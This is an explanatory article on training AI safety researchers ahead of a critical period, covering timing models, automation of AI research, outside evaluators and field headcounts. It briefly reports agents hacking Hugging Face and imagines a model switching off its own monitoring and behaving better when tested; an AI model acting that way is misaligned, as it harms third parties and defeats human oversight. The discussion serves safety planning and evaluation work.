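# Building AI safety expertise in advance of a later critical period

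## What the strategy is and when the critical period might come

Building AI safety expertise in advance is a strategy for reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters train researchers and policy specialists, and set up institutions for them to work in, before the critical period, when decisions about advanced AI have the most effect on how it turns out. Some authors call this period "crunch time". Nobody knows when it will come, and people who work on AI risk disagree about whether it has already begun, so the strategy depends partly on a guess about timing.

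Suppose an engineer enters a training programme in 2024. She learns to run evaluations, which are structured tests of an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and then works for a year or so with people who have run many. From them she picks up tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down, such as how to tell whether a model failed a hacking task because it can't hack or because someone set the task up badly. In 2026 she helps test a new model that is nearly ready for release at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, does this kind of testing. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both in partnership with the company.

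Her testing in 2026 is direct work, meaning research, evaluation or policy work on AI risk itself. Whoever taught her in 2024 was building capacity, which is the people, institutions, access, tools and trust that the field can use for AI safety at a given time. The two kinds of work compete, since someone who teaches evaluations well could usually be running them instead. Her lead time, from the start of training to her first useful contribution, was at most two years. She also had to start contributing within the payoff window, the time in which new capacity can still affect the outcome, with skills that were still useful. Depreciation is the yearly loss of useful capacity as skills go out of date and people leave.

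All of that is individual skill, which she takes with her if she resigns. The institutional capacity that remains consists of agreements that let outsiders examine an unreleased model, secure computers, written methods, and a reputation that makes a company or a minister take a bad result seriously. METR spent 11 weeks of 2026 inside Anthropic, with access to unpublished test scores, data on training and interviews with staff. Without such an agreement, even a brilliant tester could have examined only the models on public sale. METR's access still had limits, because Anthropic kept the right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

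### Why influence might peak

Expertise takes time to build, which is itself a reason to start early. The strategy as described here also assumes that influence over AI is greater in some years than in others.

The strategy first assumes that people can influence the risk from AI, since otherwise safety expertise would be no use at any date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk is not fixed and depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

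If he is right, people will learn more about what dangerous AI systems are like as those systems get closer, and powerful people will become more willing to listen. Meanwhile, fewer options will remain as companies commit to designs, governments settle on rules and, in the worst case, AI systems slip out of human control. Influence requires both knowing what to ask for and still being able to get it, so it peaks somewhere between very early and very late. The peak need not be brief, and if influence stayed high for ten years, the exact dates would matter much less.

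The question of whether to work on near-term risks or prepare for later ones predates the current models. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a page on the EA Forum, the discussion site where much of this thinking first appeared, gives two reasons to work on near-term risks. People see distant risks poorly, and only people alive now can act on present risks, while others can deal with later ones. But later risks may be larger, and building capacity now may increase the total effort that goes into them. The page recommends a mixture of both approaches.

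By 2022 people on the forum were asking whether the "time crunch" for AI safety movement-building (recruiting and training people for the field) had already come. Because training takes time, the crunch comes earlier for trainers than for researchers. Someone who expects the critical period to begin in 2028 can consistently believe in 2026 that the time to recruit beginners for it is nearly over. In 2022 people argued mostly from timelines, which are estimates of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. They can now also draw on some measurements.

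### Four candidate dates

Much of the argument about when the critical period might come concerns the automation of AI research, in which AI systems design, build and test new AI systems. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement (RSI), which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

Some people expect the critical period to come before the automation of AI development has gone far. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how, if AI takes over a large share of coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does still more of the work, so each round leaves people less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build another. On this view, safeguards have to be ready at the start. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) applies the same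 reasoning, setting two thresholds of automation and listing measures for developers to take before they reach each one. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States prepare verification measures through its AI dialogue with China, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification together. If the critical period comes this early, most beginners would arrive after it, and the field would have to rely on its standing capacity, the expertise it had maintained before it was needed.

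Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, places the critical period during the automation of AI research. In *It's Crunch Time*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, she describes a potentially short window in which AI can dramatically speed up AI research but is not yet wholly beyond human control. Safety researchers could use the same AI systems for their own work in that window. Expertise in choosing research problems and telling good results from bad would then stay useful throughout the automation. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) would do the hands-on work, but people with that expertise would be scarce.

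What OpenAI's researchers told the company in autumn 2026 partly supports this. Some complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close review, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But one researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of agents in ideas for long. Safety researchers would also need their share of computing power. In one sample week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic calls its figures conservative, and some safety research needs little computing power.

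Another view is that the critical period will come with the first serious accidents, because companies and governments change course only after being frightened. Expertise would then have to be available at short notice, on a date nobody can choose. The field would need a surge, meaning a rapid increase in the number of people working on a problem once the need is clear. That would require a cadre, a small group of experienced people who can direct and train the newcomers.

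Something like this happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend) grew 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up markedly after the company responded to the incident. The extra effort came from both new hires and researchers who moved over from other work. Anthropic moved dozens of its technical staff, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, into safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This is awkward for the simplest form of the strategy, because many of the people who took on this work were experienced engineers with no prior safety training.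 Neither company has published evidence of how much the newcomers depended on the specialists already there.

The remaining candidate for the critical period is when governments first legislate on frontier AI, because first laws are hard to undo. Amodei published his essay on November 30, 2026, and the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Anthropic* (2026), linked it to the Democrats' takeover of Congress in January. He wants compulsory risk assessments, tests and audits by an agency or outsiders it accredits. He also wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and regulators could extend that wait.

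A law of this sort calls for experts twice. While legislators draft it, they need an epistemic community, a network of experts who share methods and causal beliefs and whom policymakers consult. Afterwards somebody has to do the audits, and an official who must decide whether to extend a waiting period has to be able to read the evidence. So the deadline for policy advisers could be months away while the demand for auditors has hardly started. It's also possible that no such law passes soon. President Trump, for one, disagreed with Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

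### How far the automation of AI research has gone

By Anthropic's measure, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint explains that Anthropic's scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. OpenAI instead counts successes on single tasks. Its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for watching over training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. All these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic concedes, according to Business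 Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that the industry has no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI's work is a risk. OpenAI warns that part of the increase in its figures may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over to the agents.

METR's stay at Anthropic is the nearest thing to an outside check. METR found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on a benchmark index as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall estimate was that progress had become about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually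 slow. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In May, METR had also criticized the small sample and the framing of a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report.

### Ahead, begun or past

People who think the critical period still lies ahead can point to what AI cannot yet do. METR found no fully autonomous and highly significant contributions by AI to the most important stages of model training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the model that the company released in September. In June Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet", but added that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Rachel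 Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, told Marketplace, in *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), that now is the time to prepare. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July that also implies there is still time to prepare. They consider full automation close, and they ask the US government to build the ability to "pace" it through international coordination, which makes sense only if there is still time to build it.

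Others think the critical period has begun. After the METR findings came out in November, Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress, already looked crossed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes this remark with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Then on November 10 Anthropic declared in a stock market filing that it had met the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expects from future models, and that a day earlier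 it had said its newest released model did not qualify, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Hardly anyone says outright that the time for building capacity has passed. David Dalrymple, a scientist at the British research agency ARIA, comes closest. Storyboard18 (2026) reported that in January 2026 he described civilization as "sleepwalking" into the transition and advised technical work to control and mitigate the damage, because a full guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time. thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If expertise is useful only until then, any training that takes longer is wasted, and everyone who can do direct work should be doing it.

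The disagreement over whether the critical period is ahead or has begun is partly about words. Both sides accept that AI speeds up AI research and that people still direct it, but they differ over how much acceleration counts as the start. For someone deciding whether to train, the end of the period when expertise is most useful matters more than its beginning, and the evidence about the end is poor. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Delays can also move the end. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and waiting periods like those Amodei proposes would add months more if they became law. People also need different amounts of time to prepare. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may well be too late on the faster forecasts, while an engineer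 who already knows how to train large models can move to safety work within the year, as dozens at Anthropic did.

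## The argument for training people before they are needed

Much of the case for training people early goes back to Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, from July 2014. Ord expected work on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, to continue for several decades, and he asked which kinds of work people should do in which decade. He advised people to spend the next decade working out what to do, improving their abilities and recruiting others, and to leave more of the research on particular risks until later.

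### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's reason for waiting to work on a risk is that people see distant risks poorly, which he calls nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. AI might turn out not to be the most serious risk, or she might have picked the wrong part of the problem. Ordinary AI researchers might have done the same work anyway, or policy might have mattered more. Nobody could blame her for not foreseeing this, but she would have relied less on luck if she had waited. So, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it is done.

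Some kinds of work gain from an early start. One is course setting, which means checking whether the whole effort is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. If a field is training people for the wrong problem, finding out after one year leaves far fewer people to retrain than finding out after ten. Ord's own example is a movement that builds up specialists in a single risk when it should be training people who can work on several.

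Ord treats training as a form of self-improvement. A degree earned at 20 is useful for a whole career and one earned at 55 for only a few years, so it makes sense to study early. He also includes informal training, better time management and political influence. He applies the same idea to organisations, which benefit for longer if they become efficient or stable sooner. He counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep.

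Some work increases the amount of work that can be done later. Someone can invest an hour's earnings and buy about twice as much labour two or three decades later. Recruiting can do better, with growth of 10% a year or more until the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Ord thought an extra hour of recruiting early on could well produce a hundred extra hours later. Over 25 to 35 years, that requires growth of about 14% to 20% a year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field came, at 10% to 25% a year, so Ord's estimate had some basis. But it holds only if growth continues for decades without levelling off and the recruits would not have joined anyway. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too quickly might change its values or collapse.

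The remaining reason to start early is serial depth: some research has to be done in order because each result depends on the one before, just as builders can't start the tenth storey before the ninth. Adding people at the end doesn't speed up such work much. Ord was least sure of this factor. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how the benefit compared with the risk of accidentally working on the wrong problem.

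### What keeps its value when the problem changes

Nearsightedness matters least for resources that people can move from one problem to another. Ord lists political influence, advocates for the cause, money and the ability to earn it. If engineered pandemics turned out to be a greater danger than AI, a funder could redirect a grant within weeks, and an adviser trusted by ministers could brief them on pandemics instead. A researcher who had spent ten years on one proposed design for an AI system could apply much less of what she had learned to the new problem.

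Someone who learns to run a careful experiment, or to explain a technical result to an official, can use that skill on many problems, whereas knowledge of one model's quirks may be worthless within a year or two. Ord's argument therefore supports broad training more strongly than narrow training. Teaching someone a narrow specialty counts as self-improvement, but it risks choosing a specialty that won't matter. He expected career advice to change over the decades, from recruiting and course setting to gathering flexible resources, and finally to specialist technical work.

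He also found it "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later, and that work on growth or a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He based these rough estimates on judgement rather than data, and suggested that quantitative models might improve on his account.

Ord's judgements also depended on how much time he thought was left. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, surveyed 174 experts, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The year was 2050 for leading AI researchers. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. With less time, both factors shrink, because people can see a nearer danger more clearly and growth has fewer years to compound. The decade he wanted to give mainly to preparation ended in 2024,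 so even someone who accepted his whole argument would by now be shifting towards direct work.

In January 2026 the EA Forum drew attention to Ord's essay again and asked whether the community should have invested more in its own growth over the past decade, at the expense of research. One commenter thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that other projects had several times taken people and money from efforts that were growing well. Another linked their answer to a belief that people with short AI timelines had too much influence on the discussion. The few people who replied didn't settle the question, even with hindsight.

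### The case for early scenarios

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at FHI, accepted most of this but thought that uncertainty about when AI would arrive changed the balance. Many people will have had time to work on its risks if it arrives late, but if it arrives early, "only we are in a position" to do so. Extra work usually achieves less when more has already been done, so an hour aimed at an early scenario may be worth a lot even if the scenario is unlikely. He suspected that too little of this work was being done, partly because people hate to look silly, and someone who spends twenty years on a scenario with a 1% chance has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted that time.

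He built a simple model to see whether this could outweigh the low probability. In the early scenario, S, roughly human-level AI arrives by 2035. In the later scenario, L, it arrives between 2035 and 2085. The value of one extra unit of work on either scenario is the chance of facing that scenario times the chance that the extra unit solves the problem.

That second chance is hard to estimate when nobody knows how difficult the problem is. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the resources, so that each doubling adds about the same amount. It follows that an extra unit is worth less in proportion to the total. If people will do 100 researcher-years of work before the deadline, one more adds 1%, but if they will do 1,000 it adds only 0.1%. The value of early-scenario work relative to later-scenario work is then:

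p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant present work will be, and r is the total relevant resources that people will devote to the problem before they need a solution. The r terms are inverted because each extra unit of resources counts for less when the total is larger.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at FHI to compare a scenario where AI comes early with one where it comes later. Their median estimate was that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, which amounts to about an 18% chance of the early scenario if one of the two must happen. Their median estimate for relevance favoured the early scenario by a factor of 1.5, since people can see nearer problems better. They expected the later problem to receive 10 times the resources. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives about 3, so by these estimates an extra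 unit of direct work was worth roughly three times as much if it was aimed at the early scenario.

This calculation assumes that research today has no influence on how much research others do later. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes nearly the opposite, that work on each problem attracts more work and grows exponentially. If someone raises the total so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher than it would have been, and under the logarithmic assumption that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The value of an extra year of work then depends on how much work people have already done, not on how much they will do later, because a year is a bigger share of a smaller total. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received 3 times as much work so far. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives about 0.66, which reverses the result and makes work on the later scenario about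 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. He thought it unrealistic that growth would never level off, and noted that this assumption favours the later scenario.

Neither number is very reliable. Eight people estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other inputs without one. Their guesses for the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. In the direct-work model, using the lowest estimate for every input makes later work about eight times as valuable as early work, while using the highest makes early work about 150 times as valuable as later work. Cotton-Barratt observed that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's could change the answer from definitely early to definitely late.

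The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of resources. If it rose with the square root instead, the tenfold difference in resources would count for a factor of only about 3.2, and the direct-work model would give 1.04, practically a tie. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither scenario beats the other by several orders of magnitude, that an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other, and that people should probably put somewhat more into the early scenario.

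In the online discussion *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a reader asked what work for early scenarios would look like. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the most plausible designs for AI, working on ways to contain it and assembling good data on human values, though he admitted that all of this could turn out to be useless. Most of these projects need people who already have the skills, and he pointed out that encouraging more people into AI safety careers could take decades to produce results. His reply to Ord is therefore a reason for trained people to do direct work at once, and a reason to train others only if the training is quick. Forethought similarly advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to concentrate on AI arriving soon, and funders to look more to scenarios around 2035, because money takes time to spend well.

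### Training and research together

Ord and Cotton-Barratt treat preparation and direct work as separate uses of time. The day after Ord's essay appeared on the forum, a commenter questioned this separation, arguing that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do research, while people who only talk about it attract others who like to talk. Doing the work also teaches things that no amount of planning would. Ord had already conceded part of this, writing that early research can make a subject respectable to academics and that a movement would struggle to survive if everything stayed abstract. He still valued such research mainly for its effect on growth and direction, while the commenter thought it was also worth doing for its own sake, since somebody eventually has to do it.

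The same difficulty affects the newer version of Ord's growth argument, which Bergal (2026) makes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Bergal works on the team that funds training and recruitment at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In the simple version of the argument, a person who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles her own lifetime impact while giving up only a little research time. Bergal says this works only if persuasion is reasonably easy and the research given up isn't exceptionally good. As evidence that persuasion works, she cites her team's 2023 survey, in which 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation the team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. But the respondents already worked in the field or seemed likely to, so the survey can't show how many others went through the same programmes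 and did something else.

Bergal acknowledges that direct work also builds capacity, since it shows newcomers that there is important work to do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told her that direct work and capacity building complement each other, and that researchers should spend more time helping with the latter. If they are right, training means giving up less than the simple argument suggests when a beginner learns by helping with a real project, and more when a good researcher stops doing research to teach.

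### Conditions for the argument to work

Early training helps only if the skill lasts until it is needed. Ord limited self-improvement to lasting gains that need little upkeep, but he didn't estimate how quickly skills decay. Someone who lost 3% of a skill each year would have nearly half of it left after 25 years, but almost none at 20% a year. Skills can also lose value when AI overtakes the people who have them. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of those who start in AI safety over the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability. Others replied that this applies much less to policy and communication.

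The person also has to stay in the field, and someone who takes a capabilities role, using her training to make AI more powerful, may even do harm. A commenter under the same post, apparently on the staff of the research training programme MATS, says that its alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by 8 to 1. That is reassuring about MATS, but less so about programmes that don't track their alumni.

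The argument also requires that people finish training before they are needed. Bergal reports that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, though she accepts that short timelines weaken the case for recruiting in high schools.

If the need comes later, the trainee has more time to finish her training, but her skills also have longer to decay and she has more time to leave the field. If she finishes a two-year course in 2028, she is too late for a crisis in 2027. If her skills then lose a fifth of their value each year, only about a third of that value is left for a crisis in 2033. She can slow that loss by working on real problems in the meantime.

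## What capacity consists of

Even a well-trained person can do little alone. Suppose that in 2027 a frontier lab's newest model does much of the company's AI research, and engineers find that it has switched off part of the software that monitors it. The company has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the government wants to know whether other companies' models might do the same. Resolving these questions takes several kinds of people, along with some things that training can't provide.

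### What each component does

A researcher who can choose good problems decides what to look into first. She might suspect that the model interferes with monitoring because monitoring slows it down and training rewarded it for finishing tasks quickly. This guess is useful because an experiment could disprove it within days. Engineers who can run experiments on large models then train copies with and without the suspected reward and compare them. Evaluators measure how often the model interferes with monitoring, under what conditions, and whether it behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested.

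Security specialists cut the model off from systems it could damage and stop thieves from copying it. Outside evaluators hold companies' secrets, so they need security specialists too. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Policy staff turn findings into rules. If officials want companies to report incidents like this one within three days, policy staff have to define "incident" in a way that a company's lawyers can't easily get around. Managers decide who stops other work to help, and make sure the results arrive before the decision is made.

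All of these people depend on access to information and computing power. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, METR received a copy of Anthropic's risk report that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Investigating the imaginary model would require more, including its transcripts, details of its training and interviews with staff. The experiments would also use computing power, which safety researchers at a lab have to share with everyone else there.

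Legal authority lets officials demand documents or order a pause when a company refuses. The evaluators who work inside OpenAI and Anthropic have no such power. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies let them in voluntarily and keep considerable control over what they see, which risks they investigate and what they tell the public. Finally, executives and ministers have to trust the people who bring them a finding, or they won't act on it.

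### Why the scarcest component limits the rest

These components are complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more useful. Take two imaginary evaluators. Each needs six skilled people for four months, or 24 person-months of work, to evaluate one unreleased model thoroughly. The first evaluator employs 36 skilled people, but no lab lets it in. The second has permission to examine nine models a year but employs only two people who know how. The number of evaluations that either can finish in a year is:

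min(person-months of skilled work / 24, models open to examination)

Suppose one evaluator has enough staff for 18 evaluations but no agreements to examine any models, so it finishes none. Another has agreements to examine nine models but only enough staff to finish one evaluation. The first would still finish none if it hired 36 more people, and a tenth agreement would not help the second. If they merged, they could finish nine evaluations.

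The components can partly replace each other. An evaluator without access to any lab can still test commercially available models and develop methods for later. Money buys computing power, and both OpenAI and Anthropic moved engineers into safety work in 2026. So a shortage of one component rarely stops the work entirely, but it can leave whole kinds of problems undetected.

Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, adds that some of the worst risks may come from how a company uses a model internally before release. Others depend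 on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Even with more skilled people, tests of the final version would still miss many of these problems.

The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* lists several factors that determine how much of this work METR can take on, including whether governments require access, whether companies are willing to grant it, and whether METR can hire the right people without neglecting its research. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which helps with hiring but doesn't oblige any company to give it access.

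Some companies opened them anyway that autumn. A METR team began receiving employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each evaluation needs, they can get saved versions of models, source code and training data, and can talk with OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but noted that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

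As access improves, skilled people may become the scarcer component of capacity. Apollo Research commits six people to OpenAI for four months in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and METR has two assessments to run there in addition to its work at Anthropic. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put Apollo's staff at 19 and METR's at 31. Both may have grown since, but six people would be nearly a third of Apollo's 2025 staff.

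Anthropic has also turned to Accenture, a consulting firm with far more employees than any of these organisations. Trust is the doubtful component here, because Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Anthropic itself lists both independence and expertise among the things evaluators need. Accenture may do the work well, but a favourable report from a business partner will convince fewer people than the same report from a firm with no such ties.

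### How many people there are

McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) did technical AI safety work in 2025, and about 500 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. He listed organisations and used their team pages, LinkedIn and publications to judge how many people at each worked on safety. He describes the numbers as intuitive guesses.

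McAleese estimated growth by fitting curves to the number of people and organisations in each year since 2010. Technical staff grew by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%. At 21% a year, technical staff double about every three and a half years, which is slow if the critical period is close. He put growth in non-technical work at about 30% a year, although a straight line, which has no constant percentage rate, fits those data well.

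The real rate for technical staff was probably higher than 21%. McAleese assumed that every organisation had been as large in its first year as it was in 2025, so his data give Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. This overstates the early headcount and understates later growth. One reader who was around in 2015 would have guessed at most 30 people then, compared with the model's roughly 50, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The headline totals for 2022 and 2025 imply faster growth, of about 26% a year for technical work and 71% for non-technical work. But his 2025 list included more organisations, so part of that increase comes from better searching.

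A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley made the more basic objection that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Much of the work is done under other names elsewhere, especially in universities. The count also left out many Chinese groups. It was too low even for the researcher's own centre, which had about 18 technical FTEs rather than the 10 McAleese listed. McAleese accepted that his number was only a proxy for the size of the field.

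McAleese's headcounts may be too high in some places and too low in others. He counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Another reader noticed that McAleese always revised his figures for past years upward, and inferred that he might be undercounting the present by 50% to 100%. That inference is weak, because his new assumption about the size of young organisations explains part of the revision.

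Nobody seems to have published a count for 2026 with the same scope. If McAleese's growth rates had continued, the total would have reached about 1,400 by the autumn, but this is only a projection. The closest thing to a new count is an estimate by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, published in a March 2026 Bloomberg column that Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Glass.ai estimated that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

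Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, using a broad definition of safety that included protecting users' mental health. It counted 119 of the 373 at Anthropic, where McAleese had listed 40. Anthropic replied that even 119 "materially understates" the number, because safety work is spread across its teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three companies would give Mint's columnist its own figure. The film *The AI Doc* puts the number of people who focus on AI safety at fewer than 200. These numbers probably differ mostly because each person counted different work as safety work.

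### Which people are missing

Organisations can take on only as many juniors as their senior people can supervise. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented beginners and too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even when there is money to hire more. If three seniors can each supervise four juniors, their organisation has room for 12, however many apply.

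This shortage also makes employers extremely selective. Organisations with no time to correct a bad hire look for people who already need little supervision. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know. Beginners therefore struggle to get the experience they need to become the next mentors.

Interviewees found research taste the hardest skill to develop. It is the ability to pick promising directions, plan projects of a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. AI has made it more valuable. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code from AI agents, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

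MATS divides researchers and the people around them into three groups. Connectors start new lines of research, Iterators run experiments within existing ones, and Amplifiers manage and communicate so that others get more done. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report based on 31 interviews, found that large labs wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff also prioritised Amplifiers. By late 2025 Iterators were still in demand, but most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experiments.

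Managers are scarce for a similar reason to mentors, because growing organisations need them to keep projects moving. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding more Amplifiers is the "low-hanging fruit" of building the field. MATS has the same problem, and in August 2026 it advertised for a *Recruiting Lead* (2026) to fill more than 40 posts a year and let it double its team. Organisations also struggle to hire senior operations staff, who handle work such as finance, recruitment and contracts as a team grows. Employers tend to find either experienced managers who know little about AI safety or committed newcomers who have never run anything large.

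Policy organisations also told MATS Research that many candidates with strong technical skills don't know which government agencies exist, what powers they have or how officials make rules. Much of what they lack is tacit knowledge about timing and relationships, which people pick up by working in government. Frontier labs need engineers who can put a safety idea into a finished product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. They mostly take these engineers from their existing staff, since nobody outside can practise on their systems.

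These findings are based on impressions from interviews, few of which were about policy, and MATS chose the organisations from those it knew. Employers may also be causing some of the shortage themselves. Interviewees at a few large organisations told MATS that they could supervise more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring. Experienced professionals who tried to enter the field in 2026 complained about slow and confusing recruitment, and one went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. An organisation that takes eight months to fill a post could gain useful capacity by deciding faster, without anyone having to train more people.

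### What to record besides headcount

When a field full of beginners gains one more person, McAleese's total goes up by one whether that person is another beginner or someone who can supervise several of them, although the supervisor adds much more capacity. The total also doesn't reflect improvements in access, such as a lab letting outsiders examine its models for the first time.

Counting people by the work they do would fix part of this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has done this for AI development in the United States. It trained a classifier to recognise jobs that contribute directly to building AI systems, ran it on job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, and estimated the workforce from employees' profiles. A similar count for safety could include the academics McAleese missed and leave out the accountants at safety organisations, though it would depend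 heavily on how people describe their jobs.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures output instead, using an AI model to estimate from titles how likely each of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers is to be about safety. This avoids guessing who counts as safety staff, but companies choose what to publish, and it is hard to judge the quality of research from its title. OpenAI's own count of workweeks spent on safety is closer to what matters, because it includes people who moved over from other work. Like the other measures, though, it doesn't show whether those people could handle an emergency.

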